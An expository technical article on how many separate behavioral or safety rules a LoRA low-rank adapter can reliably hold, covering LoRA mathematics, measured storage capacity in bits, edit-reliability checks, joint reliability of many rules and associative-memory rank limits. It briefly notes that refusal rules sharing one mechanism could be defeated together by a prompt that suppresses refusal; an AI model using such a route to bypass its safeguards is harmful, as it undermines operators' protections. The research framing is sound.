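# How many separate behavioral constraints a low-rank update can reliably carry

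## Low-rank updates and what it means to carry a constraint

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, most of which sit in large tables called matrices. To change a finished model's behavior, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. With a low-rank update, the original weights stay fixed and training produces only a small correction to add to them, often well under one percent of the model's size.

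Developers use low-rank updates to teach rules of conduct as well as skills. A rule might require the model to decline questions about drug doses, or not to reveal one customer's address to another. It is hard to say how many such rules one update can hold before they weaken each other or stop working on requests unlike the training examples. No published experiment appears to have directly measured how many separate safety rules an update of a given size can hold. The evidence comes from related work on facts, tasks and prompt instructions, and it is easy to misread unless "rule", "separate" and "hold" are clearly defined.

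### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Each weight matrix W in the model turns a list of numbers, x, into another list, Wx. The list x encodes what the network has computed so far about the text. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W, so the change, ΔW, has as many entries as W, and a developer who wants ten versions of a model has to store ten whole models.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed restricting the form of the change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product supplies the correction:

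W′ = W + (a/r)BA

If W takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out numbers, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The developer picks the rank, r, before training, and a is a fixed scaling constant. A starts out random and B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from the model's original behavior. The trained pairs of A and B matrices make up a LoRA adapter.

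A reduces an input x to r numbers. Each number weights one column of B, and the scaled sum of the weighted columns is the correction added to Wx. The input therefore affects the correction only through those r numbers, and the correction is always a mix of the same r directions. Thinking Machines Lab's technical article *LoRA Without Regret* writes BA as a sum of r rank-one pieces, each pairing a row of A with a column of B. Training can spread a rule over several pieces or make several rules share one, because nothing in the formula requires each piece to hold a single rule.

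The saving is easy to work out. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, give the cost of adapting one matrix as r(d_in + d_out) trained numbers. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16 the adapter needs 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 percent of the matrix. At rank 1 it needs 8,192. An adapter normally covers many matrices, though, so even a low rank leaves a fair amount to train. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million trained numbers in a rank-1 adapter for all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. (How many bits those numbers can store is a separate measurement.)

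Low-rank updates do surprisingly well on single tasks. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and compared ranks from 1 to 64. On WikiSQL, which tests turning plain-English questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4 percent at rank 1 and 73.5 percent at rank 64. On MultiNLI, which tests judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 91.3 and 91.4 percent. But each result covers one task with one kind of answer, so it is little evidence of how well a low-rank update would carry twenty unrelated rules. Hu and colleagues also caution against expecting a small rank to work for every task, such as one in a language absent from the model's original training.

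Subtracting the LoRA correction from W′ restores the original matrix, which makes it practical to ship a safety fix as a small, separate file. But the subtraction removes the whole update, so if one adapter holds three rules, removing it removes all three.

### Constraints and their scope

Suppose an online pharmacy's customer-service model has to follow three rules. It must not recommend a dose or give a diagnosis, and must refer the customer to a pharmacist instead. It must not reveal order details to anyone who has not passed an identity check. It may promise a refund only within 30 days of delivery, and must pass later claims to staff.

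Each of these is a behavioral constraint, a rule that fixes what a model should do in a stated set of situations and leaves its behavior elsewhere unchanged. That set of situations is the constraint's scope, a term from model editing, the study of small, targeted changes to trained models. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes, and they pay special attention to inputs near the boundary. For example, the medical rule covers "Can my son have half of one of these?" even though the question mentions neither doses nor illness. "Do you stock the 200 mg tablets?" looks medical but is outside the rule's scope. A model that refuses to answer it shows overreach, which means applying a constraint outside its scope.

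*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a successful edit as one after which the model gives the new answer for inputs in scope and the original model's answer for all others. This definition works well for facts, which have one right answer. A rule of conduct usually permits many answers, so someone must also decide which responses comply. For example, a rule to refer users to a pharmacist allows any polite referral.

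Different kinds of constraint require an update to learn very different things. An arbitrary association ties one input to one output with no pattern behind it, such as a discount code and its value. The random token sequences that Tan and colleagues trained adapters to memorize are a pure example, because learning one does not help with the next. A conditional rule attaches a specified response to a class of inputs, as the pharmacy's rules do. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) works with safety policies of roughly this kind, covering privacy, misinformation, sexual content and other categories. A general disposition, such as honesty or refusing harmful requests, can matter in almost any conversation.

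A disposition may need the least capacity of these kinds of constraint if the original model already contains most of what it requires. Hu and colleagues found that a rank-4 update to one layer of GPT-3 mostly strengthened, by a factor of about 21, directions that the frozen matrix already contained but did not emphasize. Strengthening existing directions plausibly takes less capacity than storing fifty unrelated codes. This is an inference from an update trained for an ordinary task, not a measurement on safety rules. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any figure for "the number of constraints" given without specifying which kind was counted.

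### When two constraints are separate

Counting constraints also requires a way to tell two rules from one. "Do not recommend a dose" and "do not offer a diagnosis" could be two constraints or two examples of one. A workable test is whether a developer could add or remove either rule without changing what the other requires. The pharmacy could drop its 30-day limit without affecting the medical rule, so those two are separate. "Do not reveal a customer's address" and "do not reveal where a customer lives" fail the test, because dropping only one changes nothing. The dose and diagnosis rules pass, because the pharmacy could allow one kind of advice and forbid the other.

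The test has to apply first to the rules as written, to establish how many there are, and only then to the update. If it applied only to the trained model, any two rules that interfered with each other would count as one, and interference would be impossible by definition. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) makes the same distinction for instructions in a prompt. The instructions must be separable, meaning that each one determines whether its own part of the answer is correct. The paper leaves open whether the model's failures on them are statistically linked, because the experiment is meant to find that out.

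For the trained update, the mathematical counterpart of the test is weight disentanglement, a term from *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). Suppose a developer trains one weight change per task and adds all of them to the model. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) require the combined model to behave as if only one task's change were present on inputs from that task, and like the original model on inputs that belong to no task. Using a linear approximation of the network, they prove that this holds when the tasks depend on entirely different internal features. They add that real tasks often share features, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. The pharmacy's medical and privacy rules seem likely to share some features because both end in a refusal.

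Pathmanathan and Huang pursue a practical version of the same goal. In their system, a second network reads descriptions of the safety policies and generates matching LoRA weights, and an operator can switch policies off one by one. They want switching off one policy to leave the model's reasoning about the others intact. For some categories, such as physical violence, switching the policy off made responses only slightly less safe, which they attribute to the base model's earlier training to refuse such requests. If the base model already obeys a constraint, the update is not really carrying it, and counting that constraint would inflate the total. Any removal test therefore needs the model without the update as a baseline.

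### Five checks for a constraint that holds

An update reliably carries a constraint if the constraint passes all of the checks below, which use the pharmacy's medical rule as an example. Obeying the rule on the training examples is not enough.

| Check | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|
| Compliance in scope | The model refers ordinary dose questions to a pharmacist |
| Success on new wordings | It does the same when the question is misspelled, indirect or buried in a story about a sick child |
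| No overreach | It still says which tablet strengths are in stock |
| Survival | It still complies after the developer adds the privacy and refund rules |
| Retained general ability | It still summarizes complaints and adds up invoices as well as before |

The top three adapt what Yao and colleagues call reliability, generalization and locality, and the survival check extends their tests of edits made one after another. General ability needs its own line because a model can get worse at reasoning even if its answers to a sample of unrelated questions stay the same. *SCAN* (2026), a method for making long series of edits, reports general ability separately for that reason, using broad benchmarks such as the exam-style test MMLU.

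These checks can give very different results for the same model, so measuring compliance alone can miss failures. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to accept counterfactual statements, the model gave the new answer 99.9 percent of the time, and 97.5 percent of the time when they reworded the question. But it kept its old answers to out-of-scope questions only 1 percent of the time. T-Patcher, another editing method, succeeded on 80 percent of the edits themselves when applied to the model T5-XL, but on only 22 percent of rewordings.

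When the medical rule fails at the pharmacy, the cause may be forgetting, interference or brittle generalization, and the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the developer trains the medical rule in January, the privacy rule in March and the refund rule in June. If the model referred dose questions to a pharmacist in January but answers the same questions in June, that is forgetting, the loss of an earlier constraint through later training. The developer can detect it by comparing the model's responses at the two dates.

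Interference is broader, and it needs no order in time. The developer might train all three rules together and find that the privacy examples have made the model so wary of order details that it will not confirm a delivery date to a customer who has passed the identity check. Refunds then fail, because the 30-day limit depends on that date. To detect this, the developer compares the joint update with one trained on the refund rule alone. (Forgetting is the special case in which the harm comes from later training.)

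With brittle generalization, a rule fails on some requests even when it is the only rule in the update. For example, the medical rule works on "What dose should I take?" but has never worked on "Can my son have half of one of these?" More varied training examples might help, but it isn't clear that more capacity in the adapter would.

### Why averages mislead

Test reports often give the average success rate across constraints, but an operator usually needs joint reliability, the probability that all the constraints in a set hold. If failures are independent, that probability is the product of the separate success rates, so twenty constraints that each succeed 98 percent of the time all hold 67 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, they all hold 36 percent of the time. For all twenty to hold 95 percent of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time.

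The pharmacy's rules mostly govern different requests, so few conversations test more than one of them. The 67 percent chance that "all hold" is therefore most naturally read as the chance that the adapter completes a round of testing, with one request per rule, without a failure.

Multiplying the individual success rates to estimate how often all the constraints hold assumes that they fail independently. Without that assumption, twenty constraints that each hold 98 percent of the time could all hold together anywhere from 60 to 98 percent of the time, and at 95 percent each, the range is 0 to 95 percent. The available measurements come from instructions in prompts, where every instruction applies to the same response, and not from weight updates. For prompts, the product is often a fair estimate. Kutomanov reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o followed each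 of ten instructions 85 percent of the time and all ten 21 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent that independence predicts.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to twelve constraints per prompt. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41 percent of the time and all eight 5.7 percent of the time. Failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated, at 0.067 on average, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. (Raising 41 percent to the eighth power gives less than 0.1 percent, far below 5.7. Part of the gap arises because the averages mix strong models with weak ones, and the strong models presumably account for most of the joint successes.)

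Other results depart from independence in both directions. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested 231 pairs of instructions and compared how often both held with the product of their separate rates. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as valid JSON (a strict data format) together with section headings. Of the rest, about 12 percent failed together more than their separate rates predicted. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark built on a cooperative wire-cutting game, teams completed a single cut 79 percent of the time. If cuts were independent, they would complete five in a row 31 percent of the time, but they did so 52 percent of the time because a team that had worked out a procedure for one cut could reuse it.

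Rules that share a mechanism inside an adapter might behave like those cuts. If the medical and privacy rules both rely on one general tendency to refuse, they will tend to succeed or fail together. Their joint reliability will then be higher than the product of their individual reliabilities, but a single prompt that suppresses refusal could defeat both.

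## How much information a low-rank update can store

An adapter cannot hold a set of rules that requires more information than its trained parameters can store. Researchers have measured this limit, called storage capacity, in bits. The measured capacity is large, and adapters often fail long before they reach it.

### Measuring storage with random tokens

Ordinary text is a poor test of storage because a model may predict a training sentence well without having memorized it, if it has learned enough English. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by training on random sequences, a method Morris and colleagues had used on whole models. Each sequence has 64 tokens, drawn independently and with equal probability from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that was not trained on the sequence therefore needs at least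 704 bits, on average, to encode it.

The number of bits a model needs for a sequence x is −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. Any saving below 704 must be information that training put into the adapter:

stored bits = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

For example, if a sequence takes 100 bits to encode after training, the adapter has stored 604 bits about it. To find the capacity, Tan and colleagues train on more and more sequences until the total number of stored bits stops growing, then divide the largest total by the number of trained parameters. As a check, they also score 1,024 random sequences that the model never trained on. They measure less than 0.25 stored bits for each, so the reduction in bits comes from memorizing particular sequences.

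The longest runs used a model with 2.2 million parameters. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, and LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4.

| Trained part | Trained parameters | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
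| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains vectors that go in front of the user's prompt. It stored about a sixteenth as much information as a LoRA adapter of the same size.

The LoRA figures are close to an older estimate for whole models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter if they see each fact 1,000 times in training. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each cut this to 0.7 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab relied on the 2-bit figure when it argued that LoRA has enough capacity for most fine-tuning, before anyone had measured the capacity of adapters directly.

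### What changes the capacity

Three of the adapters in the table have about 37,000 parameters each, but their capacities differ because they sit in different parts of the model. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The MLP adapter stored 51 percent more than the attention adapter. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, where the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter changes the model's internal state at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions. They caution that the attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap. Thinking Machines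 Lab saw the same pattern on ordinary training data, where an attention adapter with 250 million parameters learned less than an MLP adapter with 240 million.

Raising the rank also increased total storage, slightly faster than it increased the parameter count. Between rank 1 and rank 16, storage grew roughly as r^1.13, so doubling the rank multiplied it by about 2.2.

Measured capacity also depends on training length, and was 14 to 34 percent lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter at 16,000 steps and 2.53 at 64,000, and was still improving. The published capacities are therefore lower bounds. They also come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

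The frozen model's prior training made little difference to how much the adapter could store. An adapter on a randomly initialized model at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because that model's output scores were too small to make any token very likely. Once Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number to scale those scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the same adapter on a pretrained model. This makes sense because prior knowledge doesn't help with random tokens, but rules of conduct can build on what the model already knows.

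### What supervised and reinforcement learning store

How much of this capacity an update uses depends partly on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers that the developer supplies, while reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and uses a reward to make the better ones more likely. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each prompt and scores them against one another. They used the same rank-4 adapter on a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B for both methods.

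One task was to look up a field in a personnel record, with the answer in the prompt. The researchers planted secrets among the training examples, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user, whose answers appeared only as training targets. Supervised training stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent in eight-digit ones. The adapter kept 4.5 of an eight-digit secret's 26.4 bits if the secret appeared once in the training set, 18.9 if it appeared four times and 23.8 if it appeared 16 times.

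GRPO stored none of the secrets, because a reward cannot strengthen an answer the model never gives. For each of the most frequent two-digit secrets, at most ten of the 1,536 answers the model generated in training were right.

On three-digit addition, both methods raised accuracy from 77 percent to about 94. The supervised adapter stored roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and the GRPO adapter roughly 57, though the adapter had 2.2 million parameters and presumably room for millions of bits. (These figures leave out whatever the adapters learned about addition in general.)

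Thinking Machines Lab explains that reinforcement learning needs little adapter capacity because each attempt ends in a single reward, which supplies about one bit. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about ten times that many parameters. In the lab's experiments, rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning.

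This suggests that the pharmacy from the previous section could use reinforcement learning to teach the model to refer dose questions to a pharmacist, since most chat models already do that some of the time, but that it would be a poor way to teach an exact discount code. Nobody has run that comparison on rules of conduct.

### From stored bits to recalled facts

Developers rarely train an adapter for 256,000 steps, and they need it to produce correct answers, which is a stricter test than storing bits. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested single adapters under more ordinary conditions. One dataset, PhoneBook, pairs fictional names with phone numbers, which the model must reproduce exactly. The other, CounterFact, contains statements that contradict the model's existing knowledge, such as that Paris is in Italy. They trained adapters of rank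 2 to 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of this material.

Recall improved with rank, but the gains shrank at higher ranks. At any fixed rank, recall stayed high up to a certain load and then dropped sharply, with the drop coming at smaller loads for lower-rank adapters.

These adapters failed far below the capacity implied by the random-token results. A rank-2 adapter on all of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices has around 6 million parameters, enough to store about 12 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The 20,000 tokens would contain about 340,000 bits even if they were completely unpredictable, at about 17 bits each. The adapters therefore lost facts while using less than 3 percent of that capacity. The most likely reason is short training. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps on eight examples at a time, while Tan and colleagues trained for up to 256,000 steps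 on 512 sequences at a time.

Training length may also explain why the two groups disagree about efficiency. Back and colleagues divided the largest load each adapter could handle by its number of parameters, and found the best value at low ranks such as 4. Tan and colleagues found that bits per parameter kept rising up to rank 16. A large adapter probably needs longer training to fill up. The 20,000-token maximum could also make large adapters look wasteful if they had room for more. For a developer with an ordinary training budget, though, the practical lesson from Back and colleagues stands: a higher rank buys more recall, but less than its cost in parameters would suggest. (They went on to spread facts over several small adapters, which brings its own problems of choosing and combining them.)

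The sharp drop in recall is surprising, because the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, changes smoothly. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters with too little capacity for a dataset do not hit a floor in the loss. They just learn more slowly. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, fitted a formula to the drop in average loss, ΔL, for an adapter of rank r that memorizes a text ℓ tokens long:

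ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive constants that depend on the model and the data, and b is an offset. The drop in loss grows with rank and shrinks with text length. The formula explained more than 98 percent of the variation in every setting, including texts in which the researchers had replaced some or all of the words with random tokens. They left out runs in which the average loss had fallen to 0.69 or below.

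A model can have a low average loss and still fail to recall a text exactly. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the correct token is certain to be output once its probability exceeds one half, which corresponds to a loss below 0.69. Xu and colleagues found a few tokens that stayed below one half even as they raised the rank. In one set of runs, a single position accounted for 28 percent of first errors. Each error also changes the context for later tokens, so one bad position can ruin the rest of the answer. Exact recall can therefore change abruptly while the loss improves smoothly.

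Changing the training can improve recall without raising the rank. Xu and colleagues also modified the training to concentrate on tokens still below the threshold. After ordinary training, a rank-64 adapter on one layer of a Llama-3.1-8B chat model recalled 59 percent of phone numbers, averaged over loads of different sizes. After one version of the modified training, it recalled all of them, so the adapter had enough capacity that ordinary training had failed to use.

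### How many rules would fit as text

Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of a seven-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

Suppose each rule takes 300 tokens, which is enough for the pharmacy's medical rule and several exceptions. Seventeen bits can identify one token in a vocabulary of 131,072, which is roughly the size of the vocabulary in Llama 3 models. The text of a rule therefore takes at most about 300 × 17 = 5,100 bits, so 80 million bits would hold about 15,700 rules. By the same calculation, a rank-1 adapter with 2.5 million parameters would hold about 980.

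The number of bits per rule is a deliberately high estimate, based on treating every word as random. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit of information per token. At that rate, a rule would take 300 bits, and the larger adapter would have room for more than 260,000 rules.

Even at the higher cost, the calculation assumes that the adapter runs at its full capacity, where some of the content is already missing. Tan and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B with increasing numbers of random sequences:

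| Sequences | Share of the information stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98% | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 93% | 1.91 |
| 3,200 | 54% | 2.22 |
| 6,400 | 0% | 0 |

In the last run, training brought no sequence below 704 bits, so the measured storage was zero. A developer who wanted to keep 98 percent of the content would have to plan for about 1 bit per parameter, which halves the 15,700 figure to about 7,800. Even a small loss could matter, because a refund rule is useless without the number 30.

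The ceiling of 15,700 is roughly the number of unpredictable 300-token passages the adapter could store if training used its capacity almost perfectly. An adapter of this size can't be expected to hold a set of rules that needs more than 80 million bits. A set that needs fewer bits may still fail, because the calculation only counts passages of text, and storing the text of a behavioral constraint doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

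### Storing a rule and obeying it

A model might have the pharmacy's medical rule stored word for word in its adapter, recite it on request, and still give a dose when a parent asks, "Can my son have half of one of these?" To obey the rule, the model has to recognize that the question falls under it and change its answer. The text of the rule doesn't list the many questions it could apply to or link each one to the right response.

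Experiments on a single adapter suggest that the form of the training data matters as well as its content. Back and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the introductions to recent research papers, then asked it questions about them and had another model grade the answers out of 10. The model averaged 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 after training on 40 question-and-answer pairs made from the same text, and 6.8 after training on a mixture of the original text, summaries, rewritings and questions. Part of the gain probably came from practicing the same kind of task as the test, as Back and colleagues note. Likewise, an adapter would probably learn more about following a rule from examples of the rule in use than from its wording.

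An adapter can also memorize examples without learning the rule behind them. Xu and colleagues trained adapters on 500 examples of the arithmetic rule 3x + 5y + 7, with x and y between 1 and 30, and tested them on 100 pairs from the training set and 100 new pairs.

| Rank | Correct on trained pairs | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 99% | 46% |
| 8 | 100% | 39% |
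| 16 | 100% | 41% |

This rule has only three small numbers and takes far less information to write down than the 500 answers do. The adapters still memorized the answers almost perfectly and got most new cases wrong. Rank made a difference at the low end, but raising it from 4 to 16 did not help. The modified training did somewhat better, at 34 to 54 percent on new pairs. Arithmetic poses difficulties for language models that referring a customer to a pharmacist does not, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to rules of conduct. They do show that an adapter can store a rule's examples almost perfectly and still fail to follow the rule on new cases.

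In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) show how to measure how much of what a model learns in training carries over to new cases. They add up the bits the model needs to predict the training answers one after another, learning as it goes, then subtract the bits the finished model would still need for those answers. The difference, called the excess description length, is the amount of predictive structure that training has extracted from the data and stored in the weights. It is close to zero for random labels, which have no structure to learn. The random sequences that Tan and colleagues used also have none, so bits per parameter measures almost only memorization.

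Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule. A behavioral constraint might therefore need far fewer bits than its text if the frozen model already understands the concepts involved, though it might need more if it has many arbitrary exceptions. Nobody has measured how many bits a set of safety rules needs, and without that measurement we can't convert 80 million bits into a number of constraints. *Bits That Count*, a related ICML 2026 paper, uses the same quantity to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning, which might be a starting point for such a measurement.

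Storage figures also leave out the damage an update does elsewhere. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B between 1 and 3,000 facts that it had not known, using a rank-1 adapter on the MLP layers. The adapted model recalled every fact when taught 500 and 98 percent of them when taught 3,000. The adapter was probably still far below capacity. It has a little under 2 million parameters, and 3,000 answers would take up less than a tenth of its capacity even if each were five random tokens long.

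Training still made the model worse at other tasks. After 3,000 facts, accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test, fell from 67.7 to 57.9 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy at picking the one true answer fell from 38.2 to 29.4 percent. Training on even ten facts did harm. Of the 2,732 facts that the original model had always answered correctly, the updated model never answered 409 correctly. One version trained on ten facts gave the answer "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times.

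MMLU accuracy was lower after training on ten facts (61.5 percent) than after a hundred (66.3 percent), so the damage must depend on the makeup of the training data and the training settings as well as the number of facts. Adding ten rewordings of each fact raised recall of the 3,000 facts to 99 percent but lowered MMLU accuracy to 44.1 percent. Safety training may face the same tradeoff, because varied wordings are an obvious way to help a rule work on new requests.

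Training on new facts also made the model less likely to decline to answer. Before training, it declined 15 percent of the researchers' questions, for example by replying that it could not find any information. After Pletenev and colleagues trained it on ten facts, it almost never declined. Every training example gave an answer, which probably taught the model always to give one, even though the facts had nothing to do with admitting ignorance.

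## How rank limits the number of distinct responses

A rank-3 update to a weight matrix has only three output directions to combine, so it can't produce four linearly independent responses. More training doesn't change this, even if the adapter can store millions of bits. Rank doesn't limit how many inputs can trigger a response, so even a rank-one update can attach a single response to thousands of different inputs.

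### A weight matrix as a memory

Engineers have treated matrices as memories since at least 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen described the correlation matrix memory. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still starts from it. The input vector is the key, and the output vector is what the memory holds under that key. An update ΔW adds a response, ΔWk, to the output for key k. In the pharmacy's model, a question about dosage produces a key at some layer, and the adapter should add a response that pushes the model toward referring the customer to a pharmacist.

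In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this picture to change the rules of a network that generates images. To put hats on horses, a user pasted a hat onto one horse's head and marked the heads of a few others. The method combined the marked heads into one key direction and added a rank-one matrix to a single layer. The network then generated hats on horses of many types and in many poses.

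A constraint's scope likewise covers many keys, because each wording of a request produces its own key. Two keys are similar if the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1, and orthogonal (at right angles) if the cosine is 0. Vectors are orthonormal if each has length 1 and all are orthogonal to one another.

### The smallest rank that fits

Suppose an update must send n keys, k₁ to kₙ, to the responses r₁ to rₙ. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the responses as the columns of a matrix R. The requirement is then

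ΔW K = R

If the keys are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the smallest rank that meets the requirement exactly is the rank of R, which is the number of independent directions among the responses.

ΔW must have at least the rank of R, because every column of R is an output of ΔW, and a matrix of rank r has outputs in only r independent directions. That rank is also enough. The update ΔW = RK⁺, where K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ is the pseudoinverse of K, satisfies ΔWK = R because K⁺K is the identity matrix. Its rank is no higher than that of R, because the rank of a product is never higher than the rank of either factor.

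The number of keys drops out of the answer:

| What the update must do in one matrix | Rank needed |
|---|---|
| Give 500 dose questions the same response | 1 |
| Give them the same response at different strengths | 1 |
| Carry three rules with independent responses, in any number of wordings | 3 |
| Carry three rules, where one response is a mix of the other two | 2 |
| Give n keys n independent responses | n |

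If all the keys share one response r, the update is rqᵀ, where q is a vector whose dot product with every key is 1. For any input, the update adds r scaled by the input's dot product with q. A matrix with 4,096 inputs can have up to 4,096 linearly independent keys, and a suitable q exists for any such set.

If the keys are not linearly independent, increasing the rank may not help. When k₃ is the sum of k₁ and k₂, any linear update must give k₃ the sum of their responses, even if the developer wanted a different response.

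A response in this argument is an internal direction, not a piece of text. "I can't recommend a dose" and "I can't share that address" are different sentences, but both might come from a single direction that makes the model decline, with the frozen model filling in the topic from the conversation. The pharmacy's three rules might therefore need one, two, or three directions in a given matrix, so we can't determine the required rank from the rules alone.

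### When the rank is too small

Suppose a developer has 32 orthonormal keys and 32 orthonormal responses but can only make a rank-8 update. The ideal update is a sum of 32 rank-one pieces of equal strength. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-8 approximation keeps the eight strongest pieces. Since all the pieces are equally strong, it keeps 8/32, or a quarter, of the squared magnitude.

Many choices of that quarter are equally good, because they give the same total squared error. The update could carry eight rules perfectly and drop the other 24. It could also treat all 32 alike. Each key would then get a push of 0.25 toward the right response, where 1 is the intended strength, and unwanted pushes toward the other 31 responses with a combined size of 0.43.

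A rank-8 update that treats all 32 rules alike could work for every rule if later layers react only to the strongest response. The combined error is larger than the signal, but it is spread over 31 directions, so a typical unwanted response is only about 0.08. The correct response is still much stronger than any other.

The number of associations a matrix can hold therefore depends on what counts as success, as Barnfield and colleagues emphasize. They study winner-take-all retrieval, in which the right response only has to score higher than every other. Under that criterion, even a rank-2 update can handle any number of orthonormal keys. If the responses are arranged like marks around a clock face, the update can score each one by how close it is to the right mark. With 32 marks, the right response always scores highest, but its neighbors score 98 percent as much, so a tiny disturbance would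 change the result.

With a sensible margin, the number is still large. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a rank-m matrix of width d can hold on the order of m × d associations, apart from logarithmic factors, if the keys and responses point in random directions. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculate the threshold more precisely. A square matrix of width d can hold n associations as long as n ln n stays below αd². The constant α is 0.50 for a full-rank matrix, 0.46 at half the full rank and 0.31 at a quarter. (For reduced rank, they prove that this many will fit, but they prove that no more will fit only for a simplified version of the problem.)

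For rank 16 and width 4,096, the formula gives about 13,000 associations, while exact storage allows 16 independent responses. The larger number is only a rough guide because the proof covers ranks that stay a fixed fraction of the width as the width grows, and real adapters have much lower ranks.

Neither criterion quite fits rules of conduct. The pharmacy doesn't need its model's internal vectors to match a target exactly, but a refusal that barely beats a helpful answer is a poor safeguard, because a persuasive customer or an odd phrasing could get the model to answer instead. The useful limit for one matrix is probably between 16 and 13,000, depending on how much margin the operator wants.

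### Crosstalk between stored rules

The simplest way to fill a memory is to add up one rank-one piece per association:

ΔW = r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ + … + rₙkₙᵀ

If the keys have length 1, the update's output for key kⱼ is

ΔW kⱼ = rⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) rᵢ, summed over all i other than j

The first term is the intended response. The sum is crosstalk, in which every other rule adds its response in proportion to its key's similarity to kⱼ. If the keys are orthonormal, the crosstalk is zero.

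Random keys are nearly orthogonal if they have many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine between two random keys averages 1/4096, so a typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the responses are orthonormal, the squared contributions add up, and the crosstalk from the other n − 1 keys is typically about √((n − 1)/4096).

| Stored items | Crosstalk relative to the intended response |
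|---|---|
| 41 | 0.1 |
| 257 | 0.25 |
| 1,025 | 0.5 |
| 4,097 | 1 |

Some evidence suggests that real models space their vectors out like this. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the output layers of four families of language models, where each token has its own vector. The average squared cosine between these vectors was roughly 1 divided by the model's width. However, the keys of twenty questions about medicine are probably much more alike than these token vectors.

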